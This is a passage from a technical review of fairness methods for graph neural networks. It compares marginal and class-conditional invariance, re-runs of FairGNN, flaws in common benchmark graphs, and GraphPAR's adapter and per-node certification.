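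Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Fairness Divide*, applied the idea to graphs in a method called FairGI. They criticise FairGNN for optimising only statistical parity. At the optimum of FairGI's adversarial loss, the groups have the same representations among nodes with a positive label, which gives equal opportunity but does not constrain false positive rates. They also aim for statistical parity, which the table shows is compatible with equal opportunity if one accepts the false positives. FairGI also penalises the covariance between group and prediction within a label, and differences between the representations of similar people in the same group.

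Conditioning on the label has three drawbacks. First, the discriminator can train only on labelled nodes, which are usually scarce, unless it uses predicted labels for the rest.

Differences between groups can also cause poor calibration. Suppose a value of the representation h is equally common among positive and negative people, and that 30 per cent of the people with this value are positive in group 0 and 50 per cent in group 1. A classifier that receives only h must give them all the same probability. Including the group s as an input would improve these probabilities, so the label loss still rewards the encoder for leaking s into h. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) cites Chouldechova's 2017 proof that, when base rates differ, no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can satisfy equalized odds and also make equally reliable predictions in both groups.

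Finally, people with the same label can differ in ways that matter. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. Class-conditional invariance forces the encoder to give the sick patients of both groups the same distribution of h, so the same vector stands for different degrees of severity.

### Tests on tabular data

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of invariance in September 2026. They enforced invariance with normalising flows because adversarial training had failed to remove information about sex from their X-ray encoders. A flow is an invertible network for which researchers can compute the probability of each output, so they can measure the distance between the groups' distributions directly, without training a discriminator to estimate it.

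They used five tabular datasets and, for the main comparison, removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. On Adult, where the label is whether income exceeds $50,000 and the sensitive attribute is sex, this left base rates of 0.06 for women and 0.31 for men. Each cell in the table gives averages over three seeds for no constraint, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order. The last column covers errors on both labels, unlike ΔEO in the rest of this report.

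| Dataset | AUC | ΔSP (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 40 / 4 / 17 | 28 / 40 / 8 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 30 / 1 / 27 | 5 / 31 / 3 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 43 / 5 / 40 | 20 / 28 / 28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 7 / 1 / 4 | 8 / 14 / 1 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 21 / 2 / 10 | 15 / 11 / 4 |

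Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the statistical parity gap (ΔSP) on all five datasets, but it lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.19 and widened the equalized odds gap on four of them. Class-conditional invariance lowered AUC by at most 0.03 and gave the smallest equalized odds gap on every dataset except Communities and Crime, where each row is a community and one subgroup has fewer than 80 rows. On Adult, the marginally invariant model overestimated women's chance of a high income by an average of 11.6 percentage points and underestimated men's by 11.2.

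Some of these results depend on the decision threshold, which Parikh and colleagues chose separately for each model. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the equalized odds gap on Adult was 39 points without a constraint and 6 with either kind of invariance. The marginally invariant model's gap was that small because it predicted very few positives there. On the Dutch data, marginal invariance did worst at both thresholds.

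Their seed-by-seed results for class-conditional invariance also do not match the averages. The equalized odds gaps on Adult are 41 to 48 points in the individual runs, but 8 on average. In those runs, a probe could recover sex within each label with an AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.55 in the main results. The runs probably used a different configuration that did not achieve the invariance, so the averages are the better test of the theory. Marginal invariance also does not always harm equalized odds. On the two X-ray tasks, the flows roughly halved the equalized odds gap and lowered task AUC by only 0.01, although sex remained partly recoverable.

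None of the 2,040 models that Parikh and colleagues evaluated beat the base-rate bound, but their losses were often much larger than the bound requires. On the Dutch data with its natural base rates of 0.33 and 0.63, the marginally invariant model's error rates summed to 0.70, more than twice the minimum of about 0.3.

In a follow-up on the Dutch data, part of the excess loss came from making the whole representation h independent of sex. This brought AUC down to 0.71, whereas making only the classifier's final score independent gave an AUC of 0.81 with the same ΔSP, below one point. A discriminator on h therefore enforces much more than parity in one classifier's predictions requires. The lower AUC is worth accepting only if other people will reuse h.

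A penalty that equalised the groups' mean scores within each label left the equalized odds gap at 5 to 8 points, about where it started. This is a reason to be cautious about using conditional covariance penalties like FairGI's alone.

Marginal invariance also depends on the population, because the distribution of h in a group is a mixture of the distributions for its positive and negative members and shifts when the base rate changes. When Parikh and colleagues trained on data with equal base rates and tested on data with increasingly unequal ones, ΔSP under marginal invariance rose from 2 to 19 points. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalized odds gap stayed between 3 and 5 points.

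### Task information that correlates with the attribute

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* that most fair graph methods lose accuracy because they erase the sensitive attribute, along with any task information correlated with it. Their method, FairSAD, instead puts the sensitive information in a separate part of the representation h.

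FairSAD divides the 16 coordinates of h into four channels, each with its own message passing. A small network weights every link in each channel, based on how likely that channel's hidden factor is to explain the link. To keep the channels distinct, one loss penalises statistical dependence between them and another trains a classifier to identify which channel a vector came from. The encoder is trained to make this classification easier, so the training is not adversarial. A learned mask then scales down the coordinates that correlate with s.

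More than one channel can be related to s even if the channels are fully independent, contrary to FairSAD's main lemma. For example, if two channels are independent coin tosses and s = 1 only when both come up heads, each channel correlates with s. The mask also removes everything in the coordinates it suppresses, so FairSAD preserves task information only if that information ended up elsewhere in h.

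FairSAD had the smallest ΔSP of the seven methods on all five test graphs. Its AUC was above the plain GCN's on three graphs and within 0.15 points of it on the two Pokec graphs. On the German graph, though, an F1 score of 82.3 with almost no gap between groups again suggests a model that approves nearly everyone. The separate channels appear to help on the Pokec graphs, where merging them into one raised ΔSP from 0.97 to 1.90 on Pokec-z and from 1.88 to 5.79 on Pokec-n. Merging them made no difference on Credit.

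The same experiments give only weak evidence that erasing the attribute hurts accuracy. FairGNN, which uses a discriminator, had an AUC within 0.4 points of the plain GCN's on both Pokec graphs and a higher one on the other three. Its F1 score was one to two and a half points lower on most graphs. However, FairGNN left much of ΔSP in place, so its losses may have been small because it removed little of the attribute. The base-rate bound applies to any classifier with equal prediction rates, however its channels are arranged.

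### When the labels carry past discrimination

All of these losses count any disagreement with the label as a mistake, even when the label is wrong. Suppose half of each group deserves a positive label, but past decision-makers wrongly gave negative labels to 20 of the 50 deserving people in group 0. The recorded base rates would then be 0.3 and 0.5, the same as in the first table.

The classifier in the top row has perfect measured accuracy, but it now repeats all 20 unjust labels. The classifier in the last row, with 50 positive predictions in each group, could be right about everyone if the 20 extra people it approves are the ones who were unjustly labelled. Its measured accuracy would still be 90 per cent. Both classifiers have a measured ΔEO of zero, but among people who truly deserve a positive label, the first approves 60 per cent of group 0 and all of group 1.

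The best argument for marginal invariance is that the usual discriminator never uses the labels y, so it avoids the label errors that a class-conditional discriminator inherits. Zhao and Gordon give the same reason for parity, that automated decisions should not pass on discrimination from historical data. Parikh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer marginal to class-conditional invariance, but their analysis assumes correct labels, and the conclusion does not hold where labels are wrong.

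Parity is only a partial correction, though. It equalises the share of each group that gets a positive prediction, but the task loss still uses the recorded labels and influences which people get one, so the 20 extra approvals may go to the wrong people. If the difference in base rates is real, parity instead means approving people who will default or refusing people who would have repaid.

The recorded base rates are the same in both cases, so the answer has to come from how the labels arose. In the Bail graph, all the defendants had been released on bail, and the label reflects whether they reoffended. Such records depend partly on whom the police arrested, and those arrests may have been unfair. A missed payment in the Credit graph is closer to a direct record of what happened, although the bank's terms may have made missing a payment more likely.

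## Measured accuracy and fairness on benchmark graphs

The first benchmark results suggested that a discriminator could remove most of the gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. In 2021 Dai and Wang trained FairGNN five times on each of their three graphs. With a GCN as the encoder, accuracy on Pokec-z fell from 70.2 per cent without the fairness terms to 70.0 with them, while ΔSP fell from 9.9 points to 0.9 and ΔEO from 9.1 to 1.7. ΔSP also fell from 9.6 to 0.8 on Pokec-n and from 7.9 to 1.0 on NBA, and accuracy dropped by at most 0.4 points. The base-rate bound allows such a result at this level of accuracy.

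Older adversarial methods did worse in the same experiments. Edwards and Storkey's approach, applied to an autoencoder that does not use the links, reached a ΔSP of 2.8 on Pokec-z with an accuracy of 65.4, about the same as a plain perceptron. Bose and Hamilton's filters gave a ΔSP of 3.1 and an accuracy of 65.9. Part of FairGNN's lead comes from its attribute estimator, since the older methods had region labels for only 200 users. FairGNN's covariance penalty also lowers ΔSP, so its ΔSP of 0.9 cannot be credited to the discriminator alone.

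### Re-runs of FairGNN

Several groups have since compared FairGNN with a plain encoder, usually while testing a method of their own. Liu, Chen and colleagues did so in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* for FairSNR, a 2026 method that also contains a discriminator, and Hu and colleagues did so for FairMigration. *Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness* compares FairGNN with GraphPAR, an adapter placed after a frozen encoder, and *FairGSE* compares FairGNN with a method that reweights links. Qian and colleagues ran the comparison as part of building a benchmark.

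The table gives each score for the plain encoder, then for FairGNN. The encoder is a GCN except in the row marked APPNP. The ± figures are the spread between runs, and a dash means the paper does not report the measure.

| Graph | Experiments | Accuracy | AUC | ΔSP, plain encoder | ΔSP, FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Dai and Wang | 70.2 → 70.0 | 77.2 → 76.7 | 9.9 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.5 |
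| Pokec-z | GraphPAR | 67.54 → 67.47 | – | 5.51 ± 0.67 | 1.91 ± 1.01 |
| Pokec-z | Qian and colleagues | 69.36 → 65.97 | 74.86 → 70.74 | 4.76 ± 1.00 | 2.41 ± 1.50 |
| Pokec-z | Liu and colleagues | – | 75.42 → 76.12 | 7.02 ± 1.38 | 2.73 ± 2.23 |
| Pokec-z | *FairGSE* | 69.62 → 70.06 | 75.77 → 77.43 | 2.28 ± 1.75 | 1.30 ± 0.71 |
| Pokec-n | Dai and Wang | 70.5 → 70.1 | 75.1 → 74.9 | 9.6 ± 0.9 | 0.8 ± 0.2 |
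| Pokec-n | GraphPAR | 70.11 → 68.42 | – | 3.19 ± 0.86 | 1.41 ± 1.30 |
| Pokec-n | Qian and colleagues | 70.15 → 65.71 | 74.89 → 70.40 | 7.84 ± 0.76 | 5.78 ± 3.14 |
| Pokec-n | Liu and colleagues | – | 74.87 → 73.49 | 7.17 ± 1.46 | 2.26 ± 1.19 |
| Pokec-n | *FairGSE* | 69.72 → 69.75 | 75.22 → 76.30 | 1.68 ± 1.28 | 2.45 ± 1.53 |
| Credit | GraphPAR | 69.73 → 72.50 | – | 13.28 ± 0.15 | 9.20 ± 3.35 |
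| Credit | Hu and colleagues | – | 69.87 → 67.72 | 13.40 ± 0.30 | 11.72 ± 4.54 |
| Credit | Hu and colleagues, APPNP | – | 71.34 → 69.73 | 13.51 ± 1.16 | 15.28 ± 6.78 |
| Credit | Qian and colleagues | 73.58 → 73.41 | 67.61 → 68.99 | 11.47 ± 1.56 | 4.41 ± 2.71 |
| Credit | Liu and colleagues | – | 73.80 → 71.95 | 12.53 ± 0.25 | 12.64 ± 2.11 |
| Credit | *FairGSE* | 75.71 → 73.40 | 74.07 → 70.26 | 14.63 ± 4.27 | 8.61 ± 3.86 |
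| Income | GraphPAR | 69.08 → 68.90 | – | 29.73 ± 1.43 | 15.39 ± 2.45 |
| Income | Hu and colleagues | – | 77.32 → 75.22 | 25.98 ± 0.57 | 18.68 ± 5.72 |

FairGNN reduced ΔSP on Pokec-z by 91 per cent in Dai and Wang's experiments, but by only 43 to 65 per cent in the four re-runs in the table. The loss in accuracy ranged from zero to 3.4 points.

Results on Credit are less reliable. With a GCN, FairGNN ended between 4.41 and 12.64 points. Three other comparisons, from earlier sections, gave 5.6, 12.3 and 13.5. In three of these eight experiments, FairGNN was no fairer than the plain GCN. The rise with APPNP, from 13.51 to 15.28, is less than one standard error over ten runs, so it is better read as no effect than as harm.

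The most consistent finding is that results vary more between runs with FairGNN than without it. The spread was larger in 13 of the 16 re-runs, and on Credit it grew more than tenfold in both the GraphPAR experiments and Hu and colleagues' GCN experiments. It shrank in Dai and Wang's own results on the two Pokec graphs. A single FairGNN training run on Credit could easily give a ΔSP of 5 or 15.

### Why the re-runs disagree

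The papers list 882,765, 617,958 and 1,303,712 links for Pokec-z, but much of the difference comes from how links are counted. The largest number is exactly 2 × 617,958 + 67,796, so it counts every link in both directions and adds a link from each of the 67,796 users to themselves. The same formula turns the 1,421,858 links that Qian and colleagues list for Credit into the 2,873,716 in *FairGSE*. Hu and colleagues' version of Credit, however, is actually a smaller graph.

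The number of input columns differs more. Pokec-z has 59 in Dai and Wang's experiments, 69 in Qian and colleagues', and 277 in the GraphPAR and *FairGSE* experiments. More columns give the encoder more proxies for region, but they can't fully explain the differences in ΔSP, because GraphPAR and *FairGSE* both list 277 columns and report 5.51 and 2.28, respectively, for the plain GCN. Scores from *FairProp* are not comparable because its sensitive attribute is gender.

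Tuning is another likely cause. Qian and colleagues searched a grid of settings for every method and used a one-layer GCN, with 32 hidden units for FairGNN, whereas Dai and Wang's encoder has a hidden layer of 128 units. The *FairGSE* experiments kept the settings that each rival's authors recommend. This choice may not be neutral, because a discriminator weight chosen for 59 columns may not suit 277.

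FairGNN's effect on ΔSP also depends on the encoder. On Income, Hu and colleagues found that it cut ΔSP by 39 per cent with APPNP, 28 per cent with a GCN and only 6 per cent with a jumping knowledge network.

A less visible choice is which training epoch to report. FairGNN's code discards the epochs whose accuracy or AUC on validation nodes falls below a preset level and keeps the fairest of the rest. Other papers keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss or the highest validation AUC, and neither rule considers fairness. Qian and colleagues applied each rule to FairGNN on NBA:

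| Rule for choosing the epoch | Accuracy | AUC | F1 | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest above preset accuracy and AUC (FairGNN's code) | 69.01 | 76.73 | 73.60 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.01 | 78.16 | 68.87 | 6.98 | 16.31 |
| Highest validation AUC | 47.89 | 79.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qian and colleagues' own rule | 70.89 | 76.93 | 74.80 | 1.42 | 0.99 |

The model in the third row had perfect parity because all its probabilities fell below one half, so it gave nobody a positive prediction. It still ranked the players better than the models in the other rows.

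Qian and colleagues also found that the NIFTY experiments used validation loss to select NIFTY but validation AUC to select FairGNN. Two equally good methods could score very differently under those two rules.

Their own selection rule searches for the epoch with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO among those within 5 per cent of the best validation scores, then loosens the margin in steps to 10 per cent. As printed, the search never stops early, so it always returns the fairest epoch within the 10 per cent margin. For a model that peaks at 70 per cent accuracy, that epoch may be seven points less accurate and only slightly fairer. This could explain part of FairGNN's loss of 3.4 points on Pokec-z.

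### The curve that β traces

Each value of β produces a different encoder, so FairGNN is a family of models. Plotting their accuracy against ΔSP gives a curve that starts at the plain encoder, where β is zero.

The training objective determines the target trade-off between task loss and discriminator loss. Suppose f(a) is the lowest task loss the encoder can reach when the discriminator's loss is a. Minimising f(a) − βa leads to the point where the slope of f equals β, so a small increase in the discriminator's loss would raise the task loss by about β times as much. A larger β moves the solution to a point where further gains in fairness require larger increases in task loss.

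If f has a dent, no value of β reaches the points inside it, and at some value of β a slight increase makes the solution jump across the dent. Researchers who try only four or five values, as in most of these papers, could miss the jump or mistake it for instability.

In practice, ΔSP can also rise again once the discriminator dominates, as it did in Dai and Wang's experiments, so a large β can worsen both accuracy and fairness. Liu and colleagues tried values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 for FairSNR and settled on 0.01, the top of the range that Dai and Wang recommend.

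A published table usually shows one point from each curve. If method A has an accuracy of 70 and a ΔSP of 3, and method B has 68 and 1, the table doesn't show which is better, because A with a larger β might reach 69 and 1. It would be fairer to compare accuracy at the same ΔSP, or to print both curves.

Replacing a random share p of a classifier's predictions with the more common label multiplies its ΔSP by 1 − p and moves its accuracy in a straight line towards that of always predicting that label. This gives a simple baseline even when a method is reported at only a single point. On Pokec-z, where 54 per cent of the labels are positive, reducing the ΔSP of Dai and Wang's GCN from 9.9 points to 0.9 this way would lower its accuracy from 70.2 to about 55.5, far below FairGNN's 70.0. In Qian and colleagues' re-run, the baseline would reach FairGNN's ΔSP of 2.41 with an accuracy of about 61.8.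 FairGNN's 65.97 is still better, but a plain perceptron does about as well as FairGNN, with an accuracy of 65.18 and a ΔSP of 2.76.

About 78 per cent of the labels in Credit are positive, so a model that predicts the positive label for everybody has an accuracy of about 78 per cent and a ΔSP of zero. This accuracy is higher than any in the table of re-runs, including the plain GCN's.

### Faults in the usual graphs

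A fairness method for graphs is worth testing only where the links help. Qian and colleagues found that links mostly do not help in graphs made from ordinary tables. These links were computed from the table's columns, so they mostly repeat information already in the columns. On Bail, a perceptron had an accuracy of 88.13 and a ΔSP of 0.76, compared with 84.49 and 7.43 for the GCN and 84.50 and 7.32 for FairGNN. On Credit, the perceptron was again more accurate than the GCN, and its ΔSP was 2.26, compared with 11.47 for the GCN.

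Qian and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the perceptron beat the fairness methods on every measure. On German, FairGNN had a smaller ΔSP than the perceptron (1.78 against 7.25). But FairGNN's accuracy of 69.84 and F1 of 82.11 are close to those of a model that approves every client, so its smaller ΔSP is weak evidence that the discriminator helped.

They then built seven graphs on which the links carry information about the label as well as bias. For the two synthetic graphs, they sorted 5,000 nodes into four types by s and y, which allows ten kinds of link, and gave each kind its own probability. Three more are repaired versions of German, Bail and Credit. For German, they deleted 4,000 links between people of the same group with different labels and added 2,500 between people who share both group and label. The last two, Sport and Occupation, come from Twitter.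 The task in Sport is to predict whether an athlete plays basketball or baseball, with race as the sensitive attribute. The task in Occupation is to tell computer scientists from psychologists, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

The second column below is the difference between the two groups' base rates, calculated from the group sizes that Qian and colleagues list. The other columns give results for the perceptron, the GCN and FairGNN, in that order.

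| Graph | Base-rate difference (points) | Accuracy | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 0.7 | 78.84 / 86.96 / 85.06 | 1.76 / 10.97 / 1.77 |
| Synthetic 2 | 11.7 | 71.04 / 78.98 / 74.74 | 10.52 / 22.04 / 1.17 |
| New German | 7.5 | 71.36 / 82.08 / 77.52 | 7.25 / 24.52 / 18.85 |
| New Bail | 7.5 | 88.13 / 92.21 / 91.61 | 0.76 / 9.99 / 9.25 |
| New Credit | 5.6 | 76.91 / 82.61 / 79.02 | 2.26 / 16.86 / 6.76 |
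| Sport | 85.5 | 66.92 / 95.16 / 94.53 | 30.44 / 81.13 / 78.49 |
| Occupation | 33.5 | 78.59 / 81.70 / 80.92 | 21.43 / 25.24 / 22.75 |

The GCN was more accurate than the perceptron on all seven graphs but also had a larger fairness gap on each. The results on the synthetic graphs are the best evidence in this literature that a discriminator can keep much of the accuracy gained from the links while removing the bias they add. On the first, FairGNN kept about three quarters of the GCN's accuracy gain over the perceptron and matched the perceptron's ΔSP. On the second, it kept less than half of the gain, but its ΔSP was far below the perceptron's.

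FairGNN barely changed ΔSP on the Twitter graphs. The base rates explain this for Sport, where 92 per cent of athletes in one racial group have the positive label, compared with 7 per cent in the other. A perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of about 85 points, and a classifier with equal prediction rates could be at most about 57 per cent accurate. Sport is therefore a poor test of parity, and FairGNN's ΔSP of 78.49 there is not a sign of a weak discriminator. Its results on New Bail and New German are harder to explain this way. On New German, the GCN's gap was three times the difference in base rates, and FairGNN removed less than a quarter of that gap.

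### A benchmark of pre-trained graph models

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates twelve graph methods on 25 datasets, with fairness as one of five safety tests. The methods include two self-supervised encoders and five recent models meant for reuse across many graphs. None of the twelve is trained for fairness, so the benchmark does not show how training with a discriminator compares, but it is useful as a baseline for fine-tuning such an encoder.

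The main fairness test compares accuracy on the fifth of nodes with the most links with accuracy on the fifth with the fewest. On four graphs, most methods were more accurate on well-connected nodes, and a different method had the smallest gap on each graph. One reusable model, GFT, had a gap of 14.6 points on a graph of Wikipedia articles and 3.6 on a graph of photographic products. A pre-trained encoder with a small gap on one graph may therefore have a large gap on another. A discriminator trained on region or age would not directly correct this gap, because it receives no signal about the number of links.

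Guo and colleagues also tested what happens when some classes are rare in training. On the Wikipedia graph, OFA, another reusable model, identified nodes in common classes about as well as the other models did, but it identified only 26 per cent of the nodes in rare classes. Overall accuracy and parity scores can both hide such a failure.

### Parity by approving almost everyone

*FairGSE* measures how often fairness methods take this route on Credit. Besides ΔSP, it reports the false positive rate, the share of truly negative people who receive a positive prediction. The methods below are in order of ΔSP:

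| Method | ΔSP on Credit | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FairSIN | 0.52 | 99.76 |
| FairGP | 0.74 | 84.67 |
| DAB-GNN | 1.61 | 78.36 |
| FairVGNN | 3.06 | 90.70 |
| FairINV | 4.85 | 70.86 |
| FairGSE | 5.09 | 41.45 |
| EDITS | 11.54 | 42.73 |
| Plain GCN | 14.63 | 45.96 |

The five methods with the smallest gaps have the five highest false positive rates. FairSIN predicted the positive label for almost everybody, and its accuracy of 77.88 is about what a model would score by always doing so. Since 78 per cent of the labels are positive, the positive label almost certainly means repayment, which would mean that FairSIN predicted repayment for nearly every defaulter. *FairGSE* instead describes FairSIN as calling nearly all customers defaulters.

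FairGSE has no discriminator. It learns a weight for every link to maximise structural entropy, which grows when links cross between groups and when nodes within a group have similar numbers of links. A second loss keeps the result close to the original graph. The paper also states an upper bound on the false positive rate of any classifier trained on the resulting vectors. The bound cannot hold as stated, because a classifier that labels every node positive has a false positive rate of 100 per cent on any graph. The measurements do not depend on this bound. FairGSE had the lowest false positive rate of the methods in the table, though its ΔSP was ten times FairSIN's.

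On the Pokec graphs, where the labels are nearly balanced, FairGNN did not use this shortcut. Its false positive rate was 27.2 per cent on Pokec-z, about the same as the plain GCN's 27.6, and 19.1 per cent on Pokec-n, lower than the GCN's 27.1.

### Discriminators in recent rankings

FairSNR shows that discriminators still have a place in new methods. Its main idea is that h should be sufficient for predicting the label and that changing h should change the prediction. A small network called the intervener adds a vector of at least a minimum length to h. The encoder and classifier learn to change their prediction when this happens, while the intervener learns to add a vector that leaves it the same. A discriminator behind a gradient reversal layer deals with s. (The printed loss for this discriminator is a log-likelihood that it is supposed to minimise, which is the sign error described earlier.)

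In Liu and colleagues' comparison, FairSNR had the smallest ΔSP on all four graphs, with 0.64 on German, 1.71 on Credit, 0.93 on Pokec-z and 1.12 on Pokec-n. It also had the best AUC on both Pokec graphs. On German, it again seems to have approved nearly everyone, since its F1 of 82.38 is almost exactly what a model that does so would score, and its AUC was seven points below the plain GCN's.

When Liu and colleagues removed each part of FairSNR in turn, the version without the discriminator was generally fairer than the version with only the discriminator. The full method did better than either.

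The older discriminator methods rank in the middle or lower. Among the models that Liu and colleagues could run, FairGNN's ΔSP ranked last of nine on Credit, sixth of nine on German and fourth of seven on each Pokec graph. FairVGNN ranked fourth or fifth on every graph. In the *FairGSE* experiments, FairGNN ranked third of eight on Pokec-z, last on Pokec-n and seventh of nine on Credit.

Except for Qian and colleagues, the researchers who produced these rankings were presenting their own methods, and they also chose or adopted the settings for the competing methods. Each new method had the smallest ΔSP on most of the graphs in its own paper. Qian's team included Suhang Wang, one of FairGNN's two authors, so rivalry can't explain the team's modest figures for FairGNN.

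FairGNN's original ΔSP on Pokec-z, which Dai and Wang reported as 0.9 in 2021, is also better than the best scores in two later papers, 0.93 for FairSNR and 0.96 for FairGSE. The newer methods look better because their papers compare them with re-runs of FairGNN that scored 2.73 and 1.30.

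## Keeping the encoder frozen and correcting its output

Freezing a pre-trained encoder prevents both kinds of damage that fine-tuning can do. It also lets one encoder serve several tasks with different sensitive attributes. For example, a bank could protect age when it predicts defaults and sex when it sets credit limits, whereas fine-tuning would need a separate encoder for each task. The drawback is that h still reveals whatever it revealed before, so the correction has to happen outside the encoder.

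*Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness* presents GraphPAR, which corrects the frozen encoder's output, h, with an adapter, g, placed between the encoder and the classifier. The adapter maps h to a vector of half its length, applies a non-linear function and maps the result back to the original length. It has 91 per cent fewer trainable parameters than the encoder.

The paper's case for the method includes the claim that pre-trained encoders are less fair than a plain GCN on the two Pokec graphs, but its main results only partly support this. Before any correction, the three pre-trained encoders had a larger ΔSP than the GCN in three of the six comparisons on those graphs, and in none of the six on Credit and Income.

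### Shifting nodes along the attribute's direction

GraphPAR represents the sensitive attribute by one vector, the difference between the groups' average representations:

α = (mean of h in group 1) − (mean of h in group 0)

This calculation needs some nodes whose s is known. It is done only once, because a frozen encoder's output does not change. GraphPAR then treats each node as a line segment of possible embeddings, h + tα with t between −ε and ε, that differ only in how strongly they show the attribute.

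Suppose group 1 has mean (3, 1) and group 0 has mean (1, 1), so α = (2, 0). A shift with t = 1 moves a typical member of group 0 from (1, 1) to the mean of group 1. At the default ε of 0.5, the segment for that member runs from (0, 1) to (2, 1), so it reaches only halfway to the mean of group 1.

The first training mode uses random shifts. For each labelled node it draws k values of t uniformly between −ε and ε (20 by default) and trains the adapter and classifier to predict the same label y at all of them. With ℓ for the cross-entropy loss, the objective is

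L = average over labelled nodes and over the k shifts of ℓ( C(g(h + tα)), y )

The second mode looks for the worst shift and penalises how far it moves the adapter's output:

L = ℓ( C(g(h)), y ) + λ max over t of ‖ g(h) − g(h + tα) ‖

In the printed formula, the classification loss bypasses the adapter g, so the adapter could minimise the penalty by giving every node the same vector. The code presumably includes g in that loss. GraphPAR approximates the maximum by trying k random shifts and keeping the one that changes the output most.

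The paper calls both modes adversarial training, but the adversary here is the worst-case input on a line segment, not a network trained to predict s. With no such network, and with α fixed while the adapter learns, GraphPAR avoids the circling and stale discriminators described earlier.

For a linear adapter g(h) = Gh, a shift of tα moves the output by |t|‖Gα‖, so the worst case is ε‖Gα‖. Since Gα is also the difference between the two groups' average outputs, worst-case training penalizes only the distance between those averages, not other differences between the groups. A non-linear adapter's response to a shift can vary from point to point, but its training still considers only shifts along α.

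### A certificate for each node

GraphPAR can also certify that a particular node's prediction stays the same along its whole segment. The certificate compares two distances:

1. How far the adapter's output can move. A smoothed version of the adapter adds random noise to h many times and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. A theorem about this procedure gives a distance d₁ that the output can't exceed for any shift of up to ε‖α‖.
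2. How much movement the classifier tolerates. A smoothed classifier adds noise to its input and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, and every other label has a probability of at most q, the answer stays the same for any movement smaller than d₂ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

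The node is certified if d₁, the farthest its adapter output can move, is less than d₂, the movement the classifier tolerates. With σ = 1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the classifier tolerates a movement of 1.28, so a node whose adapter output can move by at most 0.8 is certified. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the tolerance is only 0.25 and the same node is not certified. Both distances are estimated from random samples, so each certificate holds only with a stated probability.

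The certificate covers the smoothed networks, so a bank would have to use those and run many noisy evaluations per customer. With the worst-case mode and an encoder pre-trained by Deep Graph Infomax (DGI), smoothing lowered accuracy by up to about two points. DGI trains an encoder by making each node's representation informative about a summary of the whole graph.

These are the results for that encoder, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives the values without correction, with random shifts and with worst-case shifts, in that order.

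| Graph | Accuracy | ΔSP (points) | Nodes certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 75.72 / 76.88 / 74.37 | 7.87 / 5.93 / 3.81 | 28 / 37 / 90 |
| Pokec-z | 67.87 / 67.05 / 68.32 | 4.69 / 1.90 / 1.64 | 1 / 11 / 95 |
| Pokec-n | 68.58 / 68.92 / 68.43 | 3.58 / 1.19 / 1.73 | 1 / 1 / 78 |
| Income | 76.62 / 76.63 / 75.29 | 23.07 / 15.43 / 8.75 | 0 / 1 / 81 |

The paper repeated the experiment with two other pre-trained encoders, one of which was trained to predict links. Both modes lowered the average ΔSP in all twelve combinations of graph and encoder. The worst-case mode never reduced accuracy by more than 1.6 points, and it certified between 78 and 96 per cent of nodes, compared with at most 44 per cent for random shifts.

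On Credit, if the ± figures are standard deviations, the reduction from random shifts (7.87 to 5.93) is only a little over one standard error, while the reduction from worst-case shifts is almost three. Random shifts also raised accuracy and F1 towards the values a model would get by giving everyone the positive label, so part of that improvement may come from the model giving more people that label.

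### What the certificate leaves out

A node is certified if its own prediction would not change under a shift along α, whereas ΔSP compares groups. The table shows that certifying more nodes does not always give a smaller ΔSP. On Pokec-n, random shifts certified about 1 per cent of nodes and worst-case shifts 78 per cent, yet random shifts gave the smaller ΔSP. On Income, a model with 81 per cent of its nodes certified still had a ΔSP of 8.75 points.

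One reason is the range of the shifts. Suppose everyone in group 0 is at position 0 along α, everyone in group 1 is at position 1, and ε is 0.4, which is within the range the paper recommends. An adapter could output one vector below position 0.5 and a different one above it. No shift of up to 0.4 would move anyone across that point, so with little smoothing noise every node could be certified. The classifier could still give the positive label to all of group 1 and none of group 0, a ΔSP of 100 points. The range would have to be at least 1 to cover the full distance between the group means.

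The other gap is that α does not capture every difference between the groups. In the earlier example, one group sits at zero and the other is split between −1 and 1. The means are equal, so α is zero and there is nothing to certify, but ΔSP can still be large.

*FairProp* makes the same point in general form. It bounds the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities by a sum of two terms, one proportional to the distance between the group means and the other growing with the spread of the representations within each group. The second term arises because the classifier's output function is nonlinear, so groups with equal means but different spreads can get different average probabilities. Linear regression has no such function, so its bound contains only the means.

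In FairProp's own experiments, a layer that made the group means exactly equal still reduced the parity gap substantially, with negligible loss of accuracy. FairProp builds this layer into the encoder's message passing and trains it from the start, so the result does not transfer directly to a frozen encoder.

GraphPAR tested α by training a classifier to predict s from h, then moving all the test nodes along α. The classifier's accuracy fell to 50 per cent as the shift grew, and it fell less when the nodes were moved along vectors at an angle to α. This confirms only that α is close to the direction the classifier used. Adding the same vector to every node removes no information, so a classifier trained on the shifted nodes would do as well as the original did on the unshifted ones.

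### Prompts that change the encoder's inputs and layers

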